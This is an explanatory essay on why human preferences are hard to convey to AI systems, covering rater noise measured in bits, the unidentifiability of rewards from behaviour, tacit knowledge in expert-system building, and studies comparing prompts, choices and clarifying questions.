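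People seem less consistent about AI answers than about kidneys. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same one in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, that figure could easily be off by ten points either way. Choices marked "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better".

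### What noise does to a comparison

Companies that train AI systems usually compare the answers of different raters rather than asking the same rater twice. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists earlier results in which two raters agreed on 73 to 77 per cent of comparisons between summaries, 63 per cent of comparisons meant to make an assistant helpful and harmless, and 60 per cent of comparisons between pieces of music. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56 per cent of the time, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 89 per cent agreement, but its raters only had to decide whether an AI response broke a particular written rule.

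To see what these rates mean in bits, suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that both answers are equally likely to be right, and that each rater independently finds the right one with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 73 per cent of the time, p is about 0.84. The information in one comparison is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains after hearing the rater's answer:

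1 + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.36 bits.

The same calculation for the other rates gives the following figures.

| What raters judged | Two raters agree | Each rater is right | Bits per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a response breaks a written rule | 89% | 94% | 0.68 |
| Which summary is better | 73–77% | 84–87% | 0.36–0.44 |
| Which answer is more helpful or harmless | 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
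| Which music is better | 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| Which argument is more persuasive | 56% | 67% | 0.09 |

Picking one trip out of a million takes about 20 comparisons if the customer never makes a mistake. If mistakes reduce the information in each answer to 0.36 bits, it takes at least 55 comparisons, and at 0.09 bits it takes over 200.

Repeating a question can recover some of the loss. If each answer is right 84 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

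0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 ≈ 0.93.

The majority answer carries about 0.64 bits, or 0.71 if the AI also notes whether the three answers were unanimous. Both figures are less than three times the 0.36 bits from a single answer because much of the information in the second and third answers repeats what the AI already knows.

Broukhim and colleagues estimate that three or four raters give moderately reliable ratings of an AI answer, and that good reliability takes about nine. Some judgements may need more raters. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored AI output, and the average correlation between two experts' rankings was only 0.16, but almost everything received a high score, which left few differences to rank.

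### Errors that repeats cannot remove

A majority vote works only if the errors are independent. Suppose that on 16 per cent of days the woman is in a hurry and prefers whichever restaurant is quickest to book. On such a day she gives the same untypical answer each time an AI asks, so the majority of three answers from one day is still right only 84 per cent of the time. Asking on three different days would help. But repeating the question won't reveal a bias if its form always pushes her the same way, as asking for a price pushed the students towards the long shot.

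Even whether people read or hear two AI answers can affect which one they prefer. Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with two AI answers, and asked 94 people to rate the answers to some of them. Some people read the answers, while others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Each answer received about nine ratings from each group. The two groups' average ratings favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as chance would produce.

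We can't tell whether any individual would have judged differently in the other medium, because different people did the reading and the listening. Two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some prompts. But the averages within each group were fairly reliable, and the effect of listening varied between prompts by more than chance would explain, so the medium probably did change some judgements. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but length made more difference to readers. Readers mentioned "detail" more often in their comments, while listeners more often wrote "user" and "help". The two groups' favourite answers differed more often when a prompt made sense only in light of the previous exchange (68 per cent of such prompts, compared with 35 per cent of the others).

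Neither group was necessarily wrong. Someone listening to an assistant while driving may want a different answer from someone reading at a desk. More ratings from readers would make the readers' average more precise, but that average would still be wrong for the driver.

### Disagreement that is not error

In the bit calculation, we assumed that raters disagree only because some of them are mistaken. We can check this by comparing how often raters agree with each other with how often they give the same answer when asked the same question again. If everyone wanted the same thing but expressed it badly, the two rates would be about equal.

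For one pair of patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study, 53 per cent of answers favoured one patient and 47 per cent the other, so two answers from different people would agree about half the time. But individuals made their usual choice 86 per cent of the time on average. Allowing for how much this varied between people, two answers from the same person would agree about 80 per cent of the time. So most of the disagreement on this pair came from people with different, fairly steady views. Adding more raters would give a more precise estimate of the split, but an AI that always followed the majority would still go against nearly half of the raters.

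The difference is smaller for ordinary pairs. Boerstler and colleagues fitted statistical models to people's answers and checked how often the models chose the same patient. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 80 to 83 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 to 78 per cent for models of two different people. Even for an imaginary person who always followed fixed rules, the models agreed on only 89 per cent, so a good part of the apparent change between sessions comes from having only 60 answers to fit.

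Researchers rarely ask the same raters the same question twice, so we can learn little about the cause of low agreement from the agreement rate alone. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of conversations about dementia care and achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.52). The paper attributes this to the task being subjective. That seems reasonable, but the raters might also have contradicted their own answers if asked again a week later.

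### One behaviour, three explanations

Some ambiguity would remain even if people were perfectly consistent. Suppose a man orders fish every Friday. Three explanations all predict that he will order it again next Friday: he likes fish and is good at choosing what he likes, he hates fish and reliably chooses what he likes least, or he doesn't care what he eats and is following a rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a mathematical result about this problem. They describe a person by a reward R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which covers all the reasoning and biases that lead from the reward to behaviour. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An AI sees π and has to work out R.

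Let R* be a reward of 1 for whatever the person would actually do in each situation, and 0 for anything else. The following pairs then produce exactly the same policy:

- a rational planner, which picks the best action, with reward R*;
- an anti-rational planner, which picks the worst action, with reward −R*;
- an indifferent planner, which follows π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything.

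The indifferent planner would produce π with any reward, so behaviour alone rules out no reward. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. They also show that, whatever the AI then does, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and for which the AI's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

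When several explanations fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three pairs above consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be.

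A realistic explanation would need much more detail. It might include the man's liking for fish, his tendency to order too much when he is hungry, and the influence of the first price on the menu, and it would have to specify the strength of each bias. A full account of the social security number experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention would have to explain why the numbers affected chocolate more than wine. For any realistic pair (p, R), the opposite pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour and is only a couple of minus signs longer, so preferring simple explanations can't distinguish what the man wants from the exact opposite.

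They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation must be longer than the three pairs. The shortest program that produces human behaviour might contain something like human wishes and biases. The realistic explanation could then be about as short as the three pairs, but its opposite would be just as short.

### How people get around the problem

Nobody who eats with this man would conclude that he hates fish. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions that nobody could learn from behaviour alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. Assuming that people get what they want more often than the opposite rules out the anti-rational planner, and assuming that they care about the results of their choices rules out the indifferent one. It is harder to judge whether the man wanted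 his third glass of wine or had it in a lapse, and his friends may well disagree.

It can also help to know how someone reached a choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob bets as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may be trying to win his money because she trusts her cards, or trying to flatter him by losing because she trusts his confident manner. These opposite aims lead to the same action through different reasoning. An AI that could inspect her reasoning could tell them apart, provided it knew which part was about the cards and which was about Bob.

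The easiest solution is often to ask the person. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds in which an AI sees the same records of a person's life but the person wants different things. Any method that relies only on those records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however many records it has. A reliable statement from the person could settle which world it is with a single bit. The AI still has to assume that the person is sincere and knows what they want. The people who defended choices they hadn't made show that this assumption is not always safe.

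Language models may already have many of the necessary assumptions, since their training text is full of people explaining each other's motives and mistakes. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model agreed with the majority on which argument was more persuasive 72 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because a majority is less noisy than a single rater, but the model had evidently learned something that the raters' judgements had in common. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) describes a system that infers a preference from a few examples of behaviour and states it in words before making a plan. A user who read "you want fish on Fridays" could correct the statement before the system placed an order.

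But a model can predict what someone will do without knowing what would satisfy them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, discussing Armstrong and Mindermann's result, distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict their actions from doing so in order to give them what they want. A model may correctly predict that someone will drink a third glass of wine every Friday, but that prediction doesn't settle whether the model should pour it.

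### How accurate must the assumptions be?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later examined what different kinds of data would reveal to an AI that had an unlimited amount of data and a correct assumption about how people choose. It showed that people who make mistakes can reveal more than people who don't.

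A common assumption is that people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger:

P(A over B) = exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))],

where G is the value of an option and β is how reliably the person chooses. Rearranging gives

β × [G(A) − G(B)] = ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)].

If the woman picks restaurant A over B 90 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is ln 9. If she picks B over C 75 per cent of the time, it is ln 3, which is half of ln 9. So the gap in value between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. If she always picked A over B and B over C, these comparisons would show only her ranking of the three.

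This works only if her errors follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of error don't reveal the size of a preference in this way. People in the kidney studies did waver more over close calls, which supports the formula somewhat but doesn't establish its exact form. If wavering comes from mood or the way someone asks, an AI that applies the formula will mistake a changeable preference for a weak one.

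Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that an AI can misjudge β without getting people's priorities wrong. In the restaurant example, a different β stretches or shrinks both gaps by the same factor, so one remains twice the other. But even a tiny error in the AI's assumptions about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can in the worst case leave it with a reward that has almost nothing to do with the true one. Someone who skips the gym may care little about health, or may care a lot but give too little weight to next year, and an AI can't tell which without knowing how heavily they discount the future.

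These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out implausible rewards in advance may avoid some of them. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of human error led to smaller mistakes about what people wanted. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn people's biases from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

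Good predictions don't show that the assumptions are right, either. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares methods from economics and machine learning, a model with wrong assumptions can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. The error may show up only when circumstances change. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited demonstrations from one environment can leave the reward almost undetermined in another where actions have different consequences. They also show that combining sources can reduce the ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves open.

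### Where speed would help

A better channel can remove errors in sending an answer, such as typing mistakes or misheard words. It could also speed up independent repeats, but sending the answer is rarely what makes them slow. Readers in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 79 seconds on each pair of AI answers. If each comparison yields 0.36 bits, that is less than 0.005 bits per second, compared with the 10 bits per second that people can send. Pressing a button takes perhaps half a second of the 79, so an instant button would save less than 1 per cent of the time. The repeats may also have to be days apart to be independent.

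A slightly richer answer would help more than a faster one. Someone who can say "much better" or "slightly better" sends at most one extra bit, from which the AI can learn which choices are likely to change later. When the answer depends on circumstances, a few words such as "I'll be listening to this in the car" can be more informative than dozens of answers to the same question. People often won't realize that the circumstances matter, but an AI that knows they do could ask.

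The AI can learn in seconds that the woman wants to hold the party in the garden and her brother wants to hold it at the hotel. Faster communication would not resolve their disagreement, so someone would still have to decide where to hold the party.

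## What do people know but cannot put into words?

Someone can have a settled preference and still be unable to describe it. Suppose the woman's brother turns down three hotels for their father's birthday because none of them feels right, then walks into a fourth and knows at once that it will do. He would judge all four the same way next week. But when she asks what makes the fourth better, he can only say that it's "more Dad". This is *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully state. Typing faster wouldn't help him explain his choice, because he can't put the rest of what he knows into words.

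### Recognising a face

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives cycling as an everyday example of "things that we know but cannot tell". People can ride a bicycle for years with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance, and this doesn't make them ride any worse. Its example from professional work is medical diagnosis. Students learn the symptoms of each disease from textbooks, but this knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

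Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on details without attending to them. A cyclist relies on many small body movements while attending to the road, and rides worse when attending to the movements. Motion studies can identify some of these movements, but nobody learns to ride by practising them one at a time. Polanyi also considers the objection that people must be able to convey skills, since they teach them. He replies that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to discover what the teacher couldn't say.

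The difficulty of conveying a face isn't a shortage of bits. British police used to ask witnesses to build a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on. If the slides were divided evenly among five features, a witness could make 110⁵, or about 16 billion, different faces. Choosing one takes 34 bits, which a person can send in a few seconds. Yet Polanyi says such a picture could serve only as one clue among others. The slides evidently didn't match whatever people use to recognise a face.

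Another of his examples seems to favour a richer channel. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only in a film of him walking. But the extra information went to Fuchs, who only had to answer yes.

### Getting rules out of experts

Tacit knowledge became a practical problem for builders of *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described acquiring the specialist's knowledge as "the bottleneck problem" in building these programs, and the field came to call it the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. He wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". But he was more hopeful than Polanyi, and thought a second person could uncover much of this private knowledge by working through many specific problems with the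 expert.

His group at Stanford did this for PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers and a lung specialist used 100 cases to extract 55 rules, which no textbook contained. When the program reached a wrong diagnosis that followed logically from the rules so far, the specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated. Each failure led to new or better rules. On 150 fresh cases, the finished program agreed with the specialist about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the diagnoses had to match.

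Feigenbaum prints one of the 55 rules, which is about 600 characters long. If the others are similar, the full set is about 33,000 characters, which a fast typist could enter in under an hour. Feigenbaum says the specialist spent less than 50 hours with the engineers. If the true figure was close to 50, typing the rules would have taken about 2 per cent of that time, and the rest was presumably spent finding out what the rules were.

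The same group built MYCIN, a program that recommends treatment for blood infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, an account by its builders, reports that communication between expert and program was very slow. To speed it up, they let experts enter rules in something close to English and wrote software that checked the spelling and form of each rule. They had also kept the medical knowledge separate from the rest of the program to make it easier to add, but this helped less than they had hoped. As entering rules became simpler, their attention shifted to what the rules should contain. They thought the hardest part was the beginning, when the engineer has to help the expert organise their knowledge into concepts that a program can use.

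This history resembles a test of whether input was the bottleneck, though not a controlled one. The builders made input easier, and the main difficulty turned out to be something else. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of methods for acquiring knowledge, also reports that builders often put too much trust in textbooks and in how experts say they solve problems.

### The steps that surgeons leave out

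Researchers later measured how much experts omit by using *cognitive task analysis*, in which interviewers take an expert through a task and ask about the decisions and judgements involved as well as the actions. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the surgeons said with a reference list of steps, compiled partly from interviews with three other surgeons.

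The teachers left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13 per cent of the time. The researchers then interviewed the same three surgeons, who covered 44 per cent of the 46 steps when they described the operation unprompted and 66 per cent with prompting. Prompting therefore recovered about two-fifths of the steps they had left out.

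Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found much the same with an emergency procedure for inserting a shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described it unaided left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. Those who had visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them gave more complete descriptions. A surgeon interviewed using cognitive task analysis gave the most complete description, but he or she was the only one interviewed this way and may simply have been good at explaining.

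These are small studies. The reference list for the airway operation has only five decisions, so the average teacher left out three or four. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since there were so few decisions and each might take a sentence to state. The researchers attribute the omissions to automation, meaning that with practice, surgeons stop noticing that they are making a decision.

Some surgeon must have put each omitted step into words for it to be on the list, so these steps are not tacit in Polanyi's strongest sense. The percentages therefore count only omissions that some surgeon could describe. The missing share would be larger if it included what no surgeon can put into words.

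### Wrong about one's own reasons

People may also give reasons that are not the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people give a plausible cause, which may be wrong. In the best-known experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they didn't mention its position when explaining their choice.

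The main objection concerns the finding that outside observers often guessed the same reasons that people gave for their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that those people were guessing too. But if a woman says she left a party because she was tired, and a stranger guesses the same, she may still have known it directly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* calls this kind of test confounded, and also warns that the way researchers question people after an experiment can affect what they report. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has argued that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. For instance, a shopper might be right that she liked the feel of the last pair, but have no way of detecting that its position had influenced her.

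Newer evidence suggests that people know a fair amount about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several attributes and then said how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these answers and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, which suggests that the answers account for between a third and three-quarters of the variation in the fitted weights. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two or three times as many as would be expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had expected participants to do considerably worse.

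So Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is probably too pessimistic for ordinary choices, such as between flats or restaurants, where people can name most of what matters to them. If the woman tells an AI that price matters more to her than distance, the AI should believe her. It should be more cautious if she says price matters exactly twice as much.

### Thirteen choices and a prompt

An AI could learn people's preferences from what they choose instead of what they say. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods. They recruited American adults online and asked them to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each participant then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose lotteries on their behalf. Participants could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Finally, they chose one lottery from each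 of 13 new, similar pairs.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, tried to predict the new choices. One copy received only the participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the prompt. The AI's decisions could determine participants' bonuses, so they had good reason to write carefully. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose prompts revealed nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, leaving 267 participants.

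| What the AI knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| Two hard choices | about 71% |
| A prompt written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Claude was three percentage points more accurate with people's choices than with their prompts, a reliable but small difference of about four-tenths of a question out of 13. An AI that knew nothing about the person was already right 65 per cent of the time, because people often choose alike. Prompts added six points to that and choices added nine. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75 per cent, so Claude probably hadn't missed much that the choices could reveal.

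Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants and prompts for 28 per cent, and the two methods tied for the rest. Some participants showed preference reversals named after the economist Maurice Allais. They might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should stay the same. Participants who showed no such reversals did about equally well with either method. Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of prompts by about 4 points and of choices by less than 3. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of people who show reversals have more parts, which are harder to describe.

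Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, 56 per cent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. An assistant therefore can't determine which method suits users by asking whether they would rather state their preferences or show them.

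Claude's prompts show that words could have conveyed the information. Given the same 13 choices and instructions as the participants, Claude wrote prompts that did about as well as the choices themselves. Similarly, someone else could put into words what the surgeons had left out. Ellis and Huang found similar main results when they repeated the study with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but its prompts scored only 71 per cent, no better than people's own.

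Some participants may have known more than they bothered to type, which would make bandwidth part of the problem. People's prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546, or about one minute of typing versus six at an average speed. Ellis and Huang didn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to do so by letting half the participants dictate. The prompts also differed in content. People were five times as likely as Claude to use words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude was seven times as likely to use "expected" and "value". Typing faster won't make people think in terms of expected value if they don't already.

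### Two bits and two hundred

Two well-chosen questions, each asking for a choice between two lotteries, did as well as the average prompt. The two answers carry at most two bits, while a 40-word prompt has about 200 characters and carries about 200 bits at one bit per character. Choices might therefore seem a hundred times more efficient per bit.

They used about a hundredth of the bits, but the AI gained no more information about the person. We can estimate how much it gained in each case with the formula used earlier for raters, assuming that all 13 new questions are alike and that both answers are equally likely. An AI that predicts 65 per cent of the answers correctly lacks 0.93 bits about each one, and an AI that predicts 71 per cent lacks 0.87. Over 13 questions, the difference is about 0.85 bits. The same method gives about 1.4 bits for all 13 earlier choices together. The questions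 weren't alike, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that well under 1 per cent of the information in a typical prompt helped to predict the new choices. Most of the rest specified the wording, or things the AI would have assumed anyway.

The choices seem to convey a lot in a few words because the options supplied most of the meaning. Each question stated the prizes and the odds, and the AI had that description too, without which an answer like "the first one" would mean nothing. Ellis and Huang had also selected the questions carefully, and two easy ones, on which nearly everybody agrees, were not enough to match a prompt. Much of the work of finding out what a participant wanted was therefore done in designing the experiment.

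Nobody has worked out in advance which considerations matter for a birthday dinner. An AI could learn from a choice between two restaurants that the woman's father can't manage stairs, but only if the restaurants differed in that respect and little else, and it would offer that pair only if it already suspected that stairs might matter. She could instead write "Dad can't manage stairs", which is 23 characters long. Choices seem most useful when the AI knows the considerations, as with prizes and odds, but the person can't say how much each one counts. Words are better for raising a consideration that the AI hasn't thought of.

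The experiment also measured only whether the AI made the choice the person would have made. If someone's Allais-type reversals are mistakes they would want to correct, an AI that copies those reversals will score well but serve the person badly. Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so an AI that learns from choices still needs words or assumptions to determine which choices to copy.

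### Showing instead of telling

A richer channel helps when a person can show what they can't describe. A camera can record the angle of a surgeon's knife and the pause before a cut, and a folder of finished reports can reveal a house style that nobody has written down. Neither the surgeon nor the report writers have to communicate faster, because they are doing their usual work. Clark and colleagues' finding about instruments suggests that showing a task can also help people describe it, perhaps because handling the tools reminds surgeons of steps they would otherwise leave out of their descriptions.

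Sometimes a program can learn from records, without anyone questioning an expert. META-DENDRAL, a program written by Feigenbaum's group, used measurements of known molecules to learn how molecules break up inside a mass spectrometer, an instrument that chemists use to identify them. Its rules rivalled those the group had obtained from chemists, and for some complex molecules it found rules that chemists had not fully worked out. But *Knowledge Engineering* points out that hospital records can replace the expert's effort to organise their knowledge only if the records' terms are adequate for solving the problem. If doctors diagnose a disease partly by a patient's colour and never write the colour down, a program that reads their notes can't learn to do the same.

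Watching experts has a related weakness, since the reasons behind their actions can be hidden from observers and from the experts themselves, according to *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Research Council book on human performance. A film of the airway operation would show every cut, including those the surgeons forgot to mention, but not why a surgeon decided to operate instead of waiting. From a single demonstration, an AI would also have to guess which details are essential and which are habit. If it watched hundreds of operations, it might infer the reason for operating from the cases in which surgeons waited.

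Written demonstrations pose the same difficulty for language models, which may be why Morris and colleagues' model learned less from worked solutions than from being told whether answers were right or wrong. But a person who wants a report in a certain style would have to judge drafts personally or find a way to write down the standard.

### Writing down the standard

Experts can write down what they know as a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer. This is easier than writing a set of rules like PUFF's, because the expert only has to describe what a good answer contains, not how to arrive at one. People can also apply written criteria fairly consistently. The raters in *EUDAIMONIA* checked AI responses against written rules, and they agreed with each other far more often than raters usually do when choosing the better of two answers.

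However, markers can agree on whether an answer meets each criterion even if the list of criteria is incomplete. A surgeon who leaves out most of the decisions when teaching an operation could easily leave them out of a rubric for marking someone else's description of it. Every marker would then give full marks to a description with the same gaps, and an AI trained on those marks would learn to leave out the same decisions.

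Experts are more likely to notice a gap in a written standard when they see an answer that meets it but is still wrong. MYCIN's builders applied this idea in the 1970s with a program called TEIRESIAS. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS helped them trace the reasoning back to the faulty step, then correct the rule or add a new one. The builders found that working on a specific case focused the expert's attention effectively. Without such a program, the software developers whose grading criteria shifted as they graded were doing much the same thing.

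The woman's brother could use this method to find his hotel. He might send the AI photographs of the four he visited and say which one he liked. His choice carries two bits of information, and the photographs supply the rest. The AI might suggest "an old building" as a criterion, because the three he rejected are all modern. If it then shows him an old hotel with loud music in the lobby and he turns it down, he may realise that he liked the hotel he chose because it was quiet.

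## Does it help if the AI asks questions or knows the person better?

An AI that shows the woman's brother one well-chosen hotel can learn something he couldn't have put in a prompt. Good questions may do the same, and an AI that already knows him may not have to ask. Either would let people send less without making the channel any faster.

Suppose the AI has narrowed the birthday to eight equally likely plans: a large or small party, at home or in a restaurant, at lunchtime or in the evening. It lacks three bits. "Lunch or evening?" leaves four plans whatever the woman answers. "Do you want a small lunch at home?" leaves one plan if she says yes but seven if she says no, and she will probably say no. The *expected information gain* of a question is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

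- "Lunch or evening?" gives 3 − log₂4 = 1 bit.
- "A small lunch at home?" gives 3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × log₂7) ≈ 0.54 bits.

Three questions like "lunch or evening?" always identify the plan. Guessing one plan at a time takes 4.4 questions on average and seven at worst. If she needs ten seconds to consider each question and half a second to tap an answer, seven questions take 73.5 seconds. Tapping instantly would save 3.5 seconds, while asking the three questions instead would save 42.

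A question can have more than two possible answers. The answer to "What sort of party do you have in mind?" can provide all three bits at once, if she knows what she wants and can describe it.

### Which questions are worth asking

A question can yield a lot of information that hardly matters. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of someone who requests a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask what wood the table is made of rather than what the family is eating. They define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking.

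Suppose an upstairs restaurant is worth 100 points if the woman's father can manage the stairs and nothing if he can't, while a ground-floor restaurant is worth 80 either way. If the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he can't, it should book the ground floor, since the upstairs restaurant is worth only 70 on average. If it asks first, it can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 points, 14 more than if it books the ground floor without asking. Asking whether she prefers red or white napkins gives slightly more information (1 bit against 0.88), but if the right colour adds two points, asking gains only one on average, because the AI would guess correctly half the time anyway. If each interruption annoys her enough to reduce the score by two points, the AI should ask about the stairs and guess the napkin colour.

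### Answering questions or writing a prompt

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared five minutes of answering questions with up to five minutes of writing. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: saying which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some wrote a prompt describing their preferences. Others responded to yes/no questions, open questions or test cases generated by GPT-4. Everyone then judged new examples, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their prompts or answers.

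In most of the comparisons, GPT-4 predicted better from people's answers to its questions than from prompts they wrote. Yes/no questions did better than prompts on all three tasks, although the difference on the task about stealing bread could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing prompts, and often less demanding. The researchers scored each method by how quickly its predictions improved, so a useless question lowered GPT-4's score only by taking up time.

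For email addresses, predictions made from the prompts were slightly worse than those made with no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Faster typing wouldn't have helped, because the participant hadn't thought of university addresses. People also overestimated how complete their prompts were. On a seven-point scale, those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before they saw the test examples and 3.9 afterwards.

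In *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh et al., 2026), having the AI ask questions improved its answers, but rewriting the prompt with a checklist improved them more. The study gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok tasks in summarising, explaining, planning and coding, and scored the answers out of eight. Answers to short, raw prompts averaged 5.67. When the model had to ask up to three questions first, the average rose to 6.67, but this took an extra exchange. Prompts rewritten with the checklist, which covered the model's role, the context and the format of the answer, averaged 7.50 with no extra exchange.

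But the checklist prompts also contained more information. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for seven days for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian food and no driving. The new prompt is 45 words long, which an average typist could write in under a minute. Someone who already knows these details can just state them, and may need only a reminder of what to include. Questions are more useful to people who don't know which details matter. They barely helped Grok, which averaged 5.50 with questions and 5.38 without, and its final answers sometimes strayed from the task even when its questions had been relevant. The comparison had only 24 answers for each kind of prompt, and the people who ran it also did the scoring.

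### Learning to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and had another model turn the rest into an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B could question a simulated user who had the full description. It then wrote its own description of the photograph and earned a reward for each missing detail it recovered.

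Without asking anything, both the untrained and trained assistants recovered about 14 per cent of the missing details by guessing. When they asked one question per missing detail, the untrained assistant recovered 28 per cent and the trained one 78 per cent. Per hundred questions, the untrained assistant therefore recovered roughly 13 more details than it did by guessing, and the trained one about 65 more.

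The researchers tested both versions on 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions per picture and finished in 7.3 minutes, compared with 4.9 questions and 8.9 minutes with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions also improved the final descriptions about twice as much, as measured by a computer score of similarity to the full description. However, the improvements were small in absolute terms, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that people like the picture better.

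The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but the whole exchange was longer, at 267 words compared with 195 for the other assistant. Its questions were about 21 words longer on average, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, since the trained assistant did much less reasoning before each question. But people typed at the same speed with both assistants, and the better questions led to fuller answers.

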